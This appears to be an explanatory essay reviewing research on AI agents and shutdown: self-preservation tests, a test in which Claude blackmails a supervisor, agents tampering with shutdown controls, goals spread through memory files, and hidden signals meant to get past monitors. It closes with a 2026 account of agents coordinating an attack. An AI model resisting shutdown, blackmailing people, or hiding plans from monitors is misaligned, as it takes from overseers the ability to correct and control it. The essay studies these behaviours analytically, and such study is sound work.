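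In another scenario, the models chose how to configure a more capable successor. In 96% of answers, the untrained models had the successor follow the operator. The models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers.

These results are all answers to multiple-choice questions from models without tools, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. A good simulator would also give such answers if the training had only taught it to play a character who believes "I am my weights". The results are still relevant to agents, because a character with tools can act on its beliefs, but Hao and Ho didn't test that.

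Changing a model's answer about what it is may not require any training. *Models differ in identity propensities* reports two experiments that gave models an identity in the system prompt and asked them to rate switching to other identities. In the first, on a scale from −2 to 2, 15 models gave an average rating of almost 0.6 to descriptions of themselves as their weights or as a character, and −1.72 to a self-contradictory description. In the second, 13 models received one of six coherent identities, including the current conversation, all of the model's simultaneous runs together, and the model with its tools and memory. On average, they preferred to keep their assigned identity in 75% to 96% of trials, depending on the identity. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, they preferred to switch 84% of the time.

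But an identity doesn't have to be coherent to be stable. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extended the experiments in the 2026 paper *The Artificial Self* and found that models sometimes preferred to keep a contradictory identity, though the effect was weaker in newer models.

The models also differed in whether they would count other runs as part of themselves. GPT-5.2 never chose to keep an identity made up of all simultaneous runs, while GPT-4o was the most favourable to it. The authors suspect that OpenAI's training against personas that spread between conversations also made this identity less attractive to later models.

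When they started from the plain assistant prompt, 11 of the 13 models preferred the character identity to the others. A model that identifies with its character has little reason to see the end of a run as its own end, since the next conversation will probably bring back the same character. Retraining that changed its personality would be a greater loss, even if every file and conversation survived.

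## Would a simulated agent try to keep running?

An agent that knows its run is about to end may not mind. It would resist only if it had a reason to continue. Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's customer database when an operator tells it to stop. If the model is simulating a character that fears ending, the agent may plead to keep running. If the agent cares about the task, it may want to finish the last two tables first. If it has a goal beyond the run, such as influencing what the company buys next year, it may want to keep its access to the database.

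An agent needs a long-term plan only if its goal extends beyond the run. A frightened character just needs to get past the present threat, and anything that makes the operator relent is enough. If the character works towards still existing in a year, though, its fear has become a goal beyond the run. An agent that only wants to finish its task has no reason to continue once the task is done. But an agent that wants to influence next year's purchases has to consider who might shut it down before then and what would happen to its plan if they did.

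Developers mostly train agents on tasks that end. An attempt that stops halfway usually scores badly, so this training should strengthen the urge to finish. It probably has little effect on a fear of ending, because the score depends on whether the code works, not on how the character feels about stopping. A goal beyond the run gets no direct reward either, since the training program calculates the score before anything later can happen. But the training won't remove such a goal if an agent that has it scores just as well, a possibility that worries Carlsmith. And if developers train agents on tasks that take months, acting on the urge to finish will require a plan that lasts months.

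Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent can have several goals, including doing what people want, and that staying on may help one goal and hinder another. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it found on a walk but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request also gives it evidence that continuing could do harm.

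### Playing a character that fears death

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan and colleagues explain this as role-play, with nobody behind the character whose survival is at stake. Nearly everyone who says "I" in the training text is a human who can die, so a model that continues humanlike dialogue may well produce a character with a human's survival instinct. The training text also includes many stories in which an AI turns on people to save itself, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films.

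Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this. If the model can send email or use a bank account, the character's actions have real effects. If the character tricks a user into sending money, the user loses it whether or not the character really wanted to survive. A good enough simulation of someone fighting for their life will include the lies and threats such a person might use. But because the character's fear is role-played, it will probably end with the conversation.

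Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a frightened character might try to protect certain servers, the process that serves all current users, or only its own conversation, depending on what it counts as itself. It might also try to save the conversation's state so that someone could restore it later. Saving the state would be much easier than defending a data centre, and it wouldn't require the run to continue.

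Training can make a character more attached to its existence. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback increased models' expressed desire for self-preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) produced this attachment on purpose with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. In one example, the model answers "Are you alive?" by saying that it isn't alive biologically, but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work.

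They then tested the trained models in 36 scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, each lasting up to eight conversation turns. A separate model scored the conversations for self-preservation from 1 to 10. In one that scored 8, the model clearly argued for its own continuation but didn't deceive anyone or refuse to shut down, so a character can evidently value its existence without doing more than argue for it.

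### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In the best-known shutdown experiment, which Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish first released in 2025, the models still had a task to finish when they were warned of the shutdown. According to Thorstad, the researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of attempts.

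An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown came before the current task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what to do. They told three leading models how to allow the shutdown, which was to keep asking for the next problem. According to Thorstad, this eliminated the resistance. So did telling the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A character that feared ceasing to exist should have resisted more after hearing that.

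The models' behavior is therefore explained much better by a drive to finish the task than by fear of shutdown. The researchers had told them to solve the problems, and shutdown would have kept them from finishing. It is still a safety problem if a model puts its task above a clear order to stop, as Grok 4 seems to have done, but these results give no sign that the models had plans beyond the last problem.

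### Models that face replacement

Thorstad describes a 2025 test by Anthropic in which Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

This looks more like an attempt to survive than answering another maths problem does, but it also looks like the plot of a thriller. Blackmail is an obvious next scene in a story that introduces a secret affair and a deadline, and a simulator might produce it even if the character had no lasting wish to exist. As Shanahan and colleagues argue, a blackmail email sent for this reason would do the same damage.

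In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preservation without a dramatic scenario. They gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model made every decision twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed successor, with the same test scores both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which the model rejected the upgrade when playing the current system but recommended it when playing the successor.

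If a model ignored its role and recommended the upgrade with probability p in either one, its expected score would be p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, when p is 0.5. Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%, so their roles clearly affected their recommendations. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3.5%. Biased models often invented switching costs when they played the current system and dismissed those costs when they played the successor.

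However, the prompt had assigned both roles, and a model that argues for whichever side it is told to play would get a high score without any wish to survive. Migliarini and colleagues also had the models judge the same upgrades from an outsider's position. These answers mostly matched those the models gave as the successor, so most of the distortion came from playing the system under threat.

The researchers then added one sentence at a time to the prompt for two versions of Qwen3-30B, an openly available model:

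| Added to the prompt | Rate without reasoning | Rate with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests above your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| You should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

With nothing added, the reasoning version's rate varied by about 15 percentage points between repetitions, so the smaller changes in that column may be noise. Both versions resisted less when the successor was a modified version of themselves. This fits Hao and Ho's finding that a model's objections to replacement depend on what it counts as itself. An agent that sees its successor as a continuation of itself has less reason to resist replacement, but more reason to pass on its plan.

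When the models appeared under their own names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials and by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores. Its low self-preservation rate may therefore reflect excessive deference as well as good judgement.

### Clearer instructions and more ordinary work

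A model might play along with an obviously staged story, recognise it as a test, or misunderstand what its instructions require. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to reduce these problems by giving ten models seven routine computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. In one task, the agent had to submit analyses before a virtual machine shut down, and could either request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it could hand over information through an approved queue or hide notes for future sessions.

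The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Raising the stakes or adding existential language made almost no difference. In most cases the researchers confirmed, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

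In a follow-up with the official route blocked, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that their agents planned coherently against users. The agents mostly broke the rules because they were stuck.

A model may also refuse to stop because it doubts that the request came from its operator. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested this by inserting stop requests into recordings of agents at work. The recordings came from programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and real developers' sessions with coding agents. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. Across 63,000 requests, the seven models tested failed to comply 0.8% of the time in SWE-bench, 3.6% in Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in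 the developers' sessions.

Agents usually resisted much more in earlier runs without the signature check. In Terminal-Bench, the resistance rate for the openly available Qwen 3.8 27B was 47.5% without the check and 11.7% with it. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the rates were 23% and 0%. Some suspicion of stop requests is useful, because otherwise anyone who can place text where an agent will read it could stop the agent. When Biyani and colleagues hid false stop requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

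Some agents confirmed the signature and still didn't comply, so doubt doesn't explain every refusal. These cases made up less than 1% of all responses in each of the three settings. In about a quarter of the refusals in the developers' sessions, the agent put the task first. In nearly a fifth, the agent agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. When told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 took this as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix".

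The urge to finish could also explain why compliance varied between requests. Models complied most reliably when the message said that someone had cancelled the task, which left nothing to finish. In SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals rose from 1.6% near the start of the recordings to 6.1% near the end, when stopping may have seemed wasteful. But in Terminal-Bench, refusals peaked around the middle and then declined.

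The developers' sessions also partly answer the complaint that the tests are artificial. Two other models rated these transcripts, with the stop request included, about as likely to be tests as transcripts of real use. But Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the model's prompt, and only how the model responded after a stop request arrived. An agent that persuaded its operator not to make the request would get a perfect score. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about goals that come from training and extend beyond the run. Refusals also don't show that an agent could keep running if its operator cut it off, which depends on its abilities and its access to computers.

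### Training agents to ignore how long they run

Developers could also try to remove the motive to continue. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and actions until the agent shuts down. As Thorstad states the condition, the agent prefers one trajectory to another only if they have the same length. If it has no preference between two options, it chooses between them at random.

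Ordinary indifference wouldn't be enough, because an agent that was exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one would start to prefer the long one if it could complete one more report in it. With POST, the agent still prefers a good short run to a bad short run, but no improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it to the short one.

Suppose an agent that writes reports can either leave its off switch alone or spend an hour disabling it, which costs it one report:

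| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Reports if shut down early | Reports if it runs on | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the switch | 90% | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Disable the switch | 10% | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |

An agent that maximises the average will disable the switch. Under some further conditions, an agent with POST acts as though nothing it did could change how long it ran. It then leaves the switch alone, because that gives 2 reports instead of 1 if the run is short and 10 instead of 9 if the run is long. This result depends on disabling the switch taking some effort. If it took none, the agent might do it by chance.

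Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave this way in gridworlds, which are simple games where an agent moves around a small grid, collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The training gave an agent less reward if it kept choosing the same game length. The researchers measured an agent's neutrality as −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that it chooses length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also compared the coins it collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

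Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent would always extend the game, but a perfectly neutral agent would do so only half the time and collect 50.5 coins on average. Adding coins to the long game increases the loss without limit, because the neutral agent still extends the game only half the time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. The loss should be smaller where the operator decides how long the agent runs, since an agent can use extra time well without wanting it.

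POST concerns how long the agent itself runs, so it also doesn't rule out the agent caring about a long-term plan that continues after it stops. Between two runs of the same length, an agent could prefer the one in which it leaves instructions for its successor.

### Giving an agent the goal of being shut down

Conitzer develops a stranger proposal, which Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had also discussed. The developer makes shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second goal. The agent works in an inner sandbox, a restricted computing environment, with an off switch just outside it. A much stronger outer sandbox surrounds both. If the agent is too weak to reach the switch, it does the useful work instead. An agent capable enough to be dangerous breaks out of the inner sandbox and switches itself off. The developer could also set up a website that shuts the agent down when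 it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access would then go there first.

The main objection is that the agent might do harm in order to be shut down. If it could manipulate people but couldn't reach the switch, it might gather power until it could, or provoke someone into destroying it. It might also create other AI systems to make sure that it stayed off. Conitzer shows that the design would prevent dangerous AI under four assumptions:

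- Developers give every dangerous capability a weaker precursor that is enough to reach the switch.
- They test an AI at that intermediate level before they build a dangerous one.
- The AI presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions rather strong. The last one depends on people, who might respond to a shutdown by making the switch harder to reach.

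Giving a language model a goal that reliably overrides what it learned in training is also hard. Conitzer notes that a model trained to complete every objective, or given higher-level instructions to do so, might delay its own shutdown until it had finished the useful work. Similarly, in experiments by Biyani and colleagues, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but asked for a delay because it hadn't yet submitted its fix.

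A developer would also have to decide what counts as shutdown for a simulated agent. If the end of a run counts, an agent that wants to be shut down could end its reply and might never start the useful work. If every copy of the model has to stop, the agent has a reason to interfere with other runs, and it may need a long-term plan to do so.

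## How could a plan outlast the run in which it was made?

Suppose an agent that looks after a charity's website plans to turn it into an advertisement for a politician through a year of small edits, but its run ends tonight. The plan can continue only if something from tonight's run, such as a memory of it, affects a later run.

Besides the five things that Zhu and Cai say can persist separately, the state of the environment can persist too. The website agent needs some of these six much more than others:

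- *Interaction.* The conversation that produced the plan can disappear, as long as the plan exists somewhere else.
- *Task.* A later run has to know which edit comes next, either from a record or by looking at the site.
- *Episodic memory.* It helps to know that an editor reversed a similar change in March, but the plan could survive repeating that mistake.
- *Skill.* Training has already put the ability to edit a website into the weights.
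- *Environment.* Earlier edits have to stay in place, or every run starts from nothing.
- *Authority.* Without a valid password and permission to publish, a later run can't do anything.

The agent in a later run also needs a reason to continue the plan. It may share the plan's goal, or it may simply obey instructions left in a note.

A plan can reach later runs in five main ways. (Copying the model itself to another computer would be a sixth, but it depends mostly on security.)

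| Route | What it carries | How much | Who can read it | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored memory | Goals, plans and facts as text | Years of notes, though only what fits in the context window has an effect | The operator | The program doesn't load the note, or the next run ignores it |
| Text left elsewhere | Files, code, posts | Whatever the agent can write or publish | Anyone with access to the place | No later run finds it or trusts it |
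| The same weights | A tendency to arrive at the same plan | Only what the model can work out afresh | Nobody, though tests may reveal it | The cue is missing, or the developer changes the model |
| People | A character's description, prompts and transcripts | As much as someone will copy | The person, and often the public | The person loses interest |
| Training data | Traits and ideas, rarely details | Very little per document | Anyone before training, hardly anyone afterwards | Developers filter it out, or it is too rare to matter |

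### Notes in a memory store

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town called Smallville, where 25 agents running on ChatGPT lived ordinary lives. An agent's experiences soon outgrew the context window, so the surrounding program managed its memory in four steps:

1. It adds everything the agent observes to the *memory stream*, a long list of sentences in plain English.
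2. When the agent has to act, the program retrieves the entries that combine the most relevance, recency and importance. The model itself rates how important each memory is.
3. In a step called reflection, the model draws general conclusions from its memories, for example about its relationships.
4. The model writes a plan for the day and breaks it down into detailed actions, which it can revise if something unexpected happens.

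The program adds the reflections and plans to the stream too, so they can influence later behavior.

Retrieval is the weak point for a long-term plan. Suppose the program scores each note from 0 to 1 for relevance, recency and importance, and adds the scores. Three weeks ago, the website agent noted that it should change the donations page when the editor goes on holiday. Today it is working on that page, so the note gets 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, a total of 1.4. A note from this morning about a spelling mistake on the same page gets 0.8, 1.0 and 0.2, a total of 2.0. If the program loads the ten highest-scoring notes and there are ten like the one about spelling, the plan isn't loaded and has no effect. The agent can prevent this by restating the plan every day, which the daily planning step encourages.

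Park and colleagues gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two simulated days, the agents spread invitations, asked each other out on dates and turned up at the right time. When the researchers removed parts of the memory system, the agents became less believable. Even with the full system, the most common errors included failing to retrieve a relevant memory and embellishing one. An embellished memory could harm a plan more than a missing one, because later runs would build on something that never happened.

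In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest that the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory stream stating that the agent desires something. If so, its goals persist in the same way as any other stored text, and anyone who can edit the memory stream can change them.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent kind of memory, modelled on OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. The agents lost all their conversation history between sessions but kept their files. One file held ordinary memories. Another, called SOUL.md, held the agent's identity and main instructions, and the program inserted it into the system prompt at the start of every session.

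The researchers tested whether a goal could spread from agent to agent. In each session, an agent that already had the goal met one that didn't. An agent that accepted the goal and wrote it into its files then had to pass the goal on in a later session, with no memory of the conversation that had persuaded it. Each handover therefore also tested whether the goal could survive a reset.

The result depended heavily on which file the agent had used. The figures below are for goals that required a specific action, such as creating a file containing an advertisement.

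| Where the agent had stored the instructions | It passed them on successfully | It failed to pass them on | The other agent didn't accept them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The middle column matters most for a plan that an agent leaves to its own later runs. If the agent acts on its instructions in SOUL.md in 77% of sessions, and each session is independent, it acts on them in five sessions in a row 27% of the time. For instructions in another file, the figures are 32% and 0.3%. Agents often overlooked or dismissed instructions that weren't in the system prompt.

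Broader goals spread over as many as ten handovers, but they often changed along the way. An argument for American dominance turned into a concern for the type of processor and operating system the agents ran on. Agents restated the goal in their own words and mixed it with their default instructions to be helpful. Text that agents copied exactly lasted much longer.

The researchers supplied all of these goals, using an automated search to find versions that spread well. The experiment shows that a memory file can carry an unwanted goal through many resets, but it doesn't show that agents write such goals themselves.

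A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents immune to them, even when the researchers searched for messages that would get past the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the other agent to delete the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow the instructions when they were already in its own SOUL.md, and warned the agent it met. Capability alone didn't protect a model, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmful goals generally spread less well than harmless ones, and none of the harmful ideologies spread among Haiku agents in this experiment.

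### Text and changes left elsewhere

An agent without a memory of its own can still pass a plan to later runs by leaving it in a shared place that they will read, such as a company's code or a public web page. In another experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, six agents shared a programming project, and one had instructions to convert the others to a cause. When the cause was AI supremacy and the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, some converts wrote manifestos into the shared folder. Some also edited a start-up script so that their message would appear whenever someone opened a command line. More serious actions were rare, though in one of 20 trials an agent tried to write to the settings of the cloud service it was running on.

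Unlike a note, the edited script doesn't need a later run to read and believe it. Another of the researchers' test goals was to alter the program that records changes to code so that it would add a mark to every file a user saved with it. A hidden flaw like this needs no further runs, but it can't adapt, and its effect ends when someone notices the marks and repairs the program.

Public text reaches agents in more runs, but they have less reason to trust it. The researchers built a small imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to evolve posts that would spread there. Most attempts failed, although a hybrid version had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash. The agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and other posts diluted the message. Agents working on the same task will probably trust each other's notes more, which matters for the message boards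 that agents used in 2026.

Ordinary work left in the same place can also displace a plan. Some agents that carried an unwanted goal found files from a half-finished programming task, resumed the task and failed to pass the goal on. Nearly everything an agent reads in a company's folders will remind it of the company's task.

### Copies that arrive at the same plan

To coordinate without prior agreement, separate runs need a shared disposition, which the weights can supply, and a cue that each run sees, such as the date or the state of a website. Similarly, two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station without having agreed on it, because they both want to meet and the station stands out to both.

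The runs also have to make the same arbitrary choices. Suppose a plan involves ten choices between two equally good options, and the model picks one option 90% of the time in each. Two runs agree on a given choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all ten with probability 0.14. If the model picks the more likely option 99% of the time, the probability of agreeing on all ten is 0.82.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of agreement in more than 20 models, using multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If n players answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)). For example, if seven of ten players agree and the other three each choose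 a different option, the index is 42/90, or 0.47.

When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. This advantage shrank when both were told to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where some of the obvious choices depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed substantially more than a mixed group, so a plan that relies on shared weights might partly survive an update to a related model.

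More reasoning didn't improve coordination. At higher reasoning settings, the open model GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose arbitrarily, such as by picking the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the options for each run, so copies that all picked the first one could still make different choices.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players in a game were running the same model. The players chose once, at the same time, without communicating. The researchers compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A score of 0 meant doing as well as the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 meant the best possible joint result and −1 meant the worst.

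Gemini 3.5 Flash got the best joint result in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded or came close in four. The 11 smaller open models varied much more. They had particular trouble when both players gained by choosing different actions. Several scored below −0.5, since two copies that reason identically tend to make the same choice.

Only the open models played in teams, because running the two larger ones would have cost too much. When each player had three possible actions instead of two, nearly all the models did worse than the equilibrium in most types of game.

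A plan with several stages resembles the games in which players have to do different things. If five runs all start with stage one, the plan never reaches stage two. But if a run can see from its environment that stage one is finished, it can move on to stage two. Copies that follow a plan without sending each other messages will therefore usually depend on changes that earlier runs made to the environment.

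The models in both studies were told what game they were playing, so the studies measure an ability and provide no evidence that copies share a secret plan. Such copies would exchange no messages that anyone could intercept, but each copy would have to rediscover whatever earlier ones had learned.

### People who carry a character onward

In 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting long texts on Reddit on behalf of characters that they said had awakened in their chats. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) calls these characters Spiral Personas, after a symbol they used repeatedly. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April, mostly involving GPT-4o.

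In Lopez's account, a typical user reported an awakening in April, was posting the character's manifestos by May, and was working on a project with the character by June. Some of these projects carried the character beyond the original chat. A *seed* was a short prompt meant to produce the same sort of character in someone else's chat. A *spore* was a collection of text that defined a particular character, so a user could bring it back later or move it to another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and they produced the right sort of character about half the time.

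Unlike a memory file, people can help a plan along by trying again when a prompt fails, switching companies, paying for a subscription and arguing with the developer. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned for its return and got it back within a few days.

The evidence that the characters deliberately planned to spread is weak. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is that they are humanlike, usually not malicious, and spread mostly by accident. Some characters wrote protocols for replacing civilisation, but Lopez found these silly and unrealistic. Selection could explain much of the pattern, because among millions of chats, the texts that spread are those that move readers to repost them, whether or not anyone intended it.

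Lopez collected the cases by hand from hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts and found few full transcripts, so in most cases it is hard to tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested spreading the text. The search also can't show how common the phenomenon was, because it would miss people who kept their characters private.

A commenter objected that Lopez had studied the texts closely but said little about what the users believed. Someone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to post its appeals, which the commenter would call misguided altruism rather than parasitism. Lopez answered that a parasite's host can be willing, and that the chatbots had also encouraged an inflated sense of self-importance in users. The essay *Persona Parasitology* considers the comparison with parasites fruitful, but notes that people had mostly used it to describe the phenomenon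 and had not yet used it to make predictions.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used much better records, with 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, which supports Lopez's description of such chats. But many of the participants came from a support group and others from news stories, so the figure can't be generalized to typical users. The study also doesn't show characters spreading from one person to another.

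It isn't clear how much these characters depended on ChatGPT's own memory. Some users credited a 10 April update that let ChatGPT remember past chats. Lopez thinks a 27 March update is a better explanation, because the increase started before the memory feature arrived.

### Outputs that enter later training data

According to Lopez, many of the manifestos were explicitly intended to get the characters' ideas into the training data of the next generation of models. Language models seem to come up with this strategy easily. In one of the programming experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent discussing AI welfare wrote to another that their ideas would remain in future training data even if someone erased them.

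Training can pass on traits from one model to another. Chatbots from other companies have sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT, probably because so many of its answers are on the web. But claiming to be ChatGPT is a simple trait that appears in a huge number of documents, and a detailed plan would appear in very few. Suppose users post a 2,000-token manifesto a thousand times, and a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens. The manifesto would make up one ten-millionth of the training data, or much less if the developer removes duplicates.

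Rare text can still have an effect if nothing else covers its subject. A model might learn to associate an unusual name with a particular character, and a prompt containing that name could then lead the model to simulate that character again. But someone would have to write that prompt, and the manifesto's author can't control what else the model learns about the name.

This route is also slow, since months may pass before anyone trains a model on the text. Lopez recommends that developers remove such material from their training data. That is easiest before training, while people can still read and search the text. After training, its influence is spread across the weights, and developers can only test for it. Lopez documents the attempt to influence later models but gives no example of a model that picked up a plan this way.

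### Could a stored plan stay secret?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language model would find it very hard to use an agent for secret purposes. They imagine a future model, GPT-10, that has developed its own goals and runs inside an agent whose task is to organise a Valentine's Day party. The model gets no information that an agent will act on its answers, so it wouldn't know which answers would steer the agent. The model's weights don't change while it is in use, so it could keep a long-term plan only in the agent's memory, where people could read it. They suggest having a less capable model check every plan and block any it finds dangerous.

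In their more optimistic example, they calculate that language agents lower the probability of catastrophe from Carlsmith's estimate of 10% to 0.05%. They attribute a tenfold reduction to people finding and disabling agents that seek power. Without that reduction, the probability would be about 0.5%.

The assumption that the model lacks information about being part of an agent is weaker now, because developers train models to work as agents and the prompts usually describe the tools and files. The claim that a stored plan would be readable is stronger, but that only helps if someone reads it. If a company has 1,000 agents and each stores 50,000 tokens of notes a day, they produce about 37.5 million words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the company would need more than 300 full-time readers.

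A program could do most of this reading. Suppose the notes average 500 tokens, so there are 100,000 a day, and an automated monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. People would have to check about 100 false alarms a day. If the monitor catches 90% of notes from a hostile plan and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five notes of a plan that needs five is 1 in 100,000. But if all five are written in a style the monitor doesn't recognise, it may miss them all.

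The later agent also has to find the notes. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, instructions worked best in the file that the program loaded every time, which is also the easiest place for an operator to look. Agents usually failed to act on instructions stored elsewhere. A monitor can also concentrate on the notes that the program puts into the context window, because the rest don't affect the agent.

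Misleading notes are harder to deal with than a large number of notes. One of the test goals in *Mind Viruses* made agents delete a user's personal files. The note described this as cleaning up after the machine's previous user, and agents accepted the explanation and passed it on. A human could have read every word without learning that the explanation was false, and the later agents didn't know either. Agents can therefore continue a plan across runs even if they don't share its goal and would refuse if they understood it.

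A model's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its answer. In a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes gave plausible reasons for answers that came from a bias in the prompt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried by this, partly because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But if it occurs when an agent writes its memory, the file will contain the plausible reason rather than what determined the answer.

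Agents could also try to hide the message itself. Lopez found two Spiral Personas talking in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their users probably couldn't follow the conversation, but anyone can decode base64 in seconds. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested whether ordinary-looking text could carry a signal to another copy of the same model. Only one of seven models managed this reliably. A signal conveys much less information than a plan, but a later run that shares the goal could use it to decide when to act.

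The argument doesn't cover memory that isn't text. If developers let agents learn from each day's work by updating their weights, a plan could persist as changes to billions of numbers, which nobody knows how to read the way we read text. Papadopoulos and colleagues also cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues on agents that shift each other's dispositions through their messages without either agent noticing. People can read those messages, but their meaning doesn't reveal the effect.

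With fixed weights, hiding a plan tends to limit how much detail it can contain. If each run works out the plan afresh, nobody can find it by reading the files, but it can't include details that an earlier run discovered, such as the editor's holiday dates or the password. An agent that needs those details later has to store them somewhere. In an ordinary memory file, they would look like notes that any careful website assistant would keep.

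## What happened when short-lived agents shared notes in 2026?

In most experiments on handovers between agents, researchers supplied the goal that the agents passed on. In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another without being told to, mostly in settings where OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. Some traded answers on an old German wiki. Others built a message board inside OpenAI's systems and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

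### Answers on an old wiki

In late August, researchers searching the internet for unauthorised AI agents found thousands of messages on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The site had received only about 20 ordinary edits in the previous ten years. The writers used names such as OAIResearchMar26, and nearly all the edits came from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. OpenAI told Reuters, which first reported the discovery, that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face.

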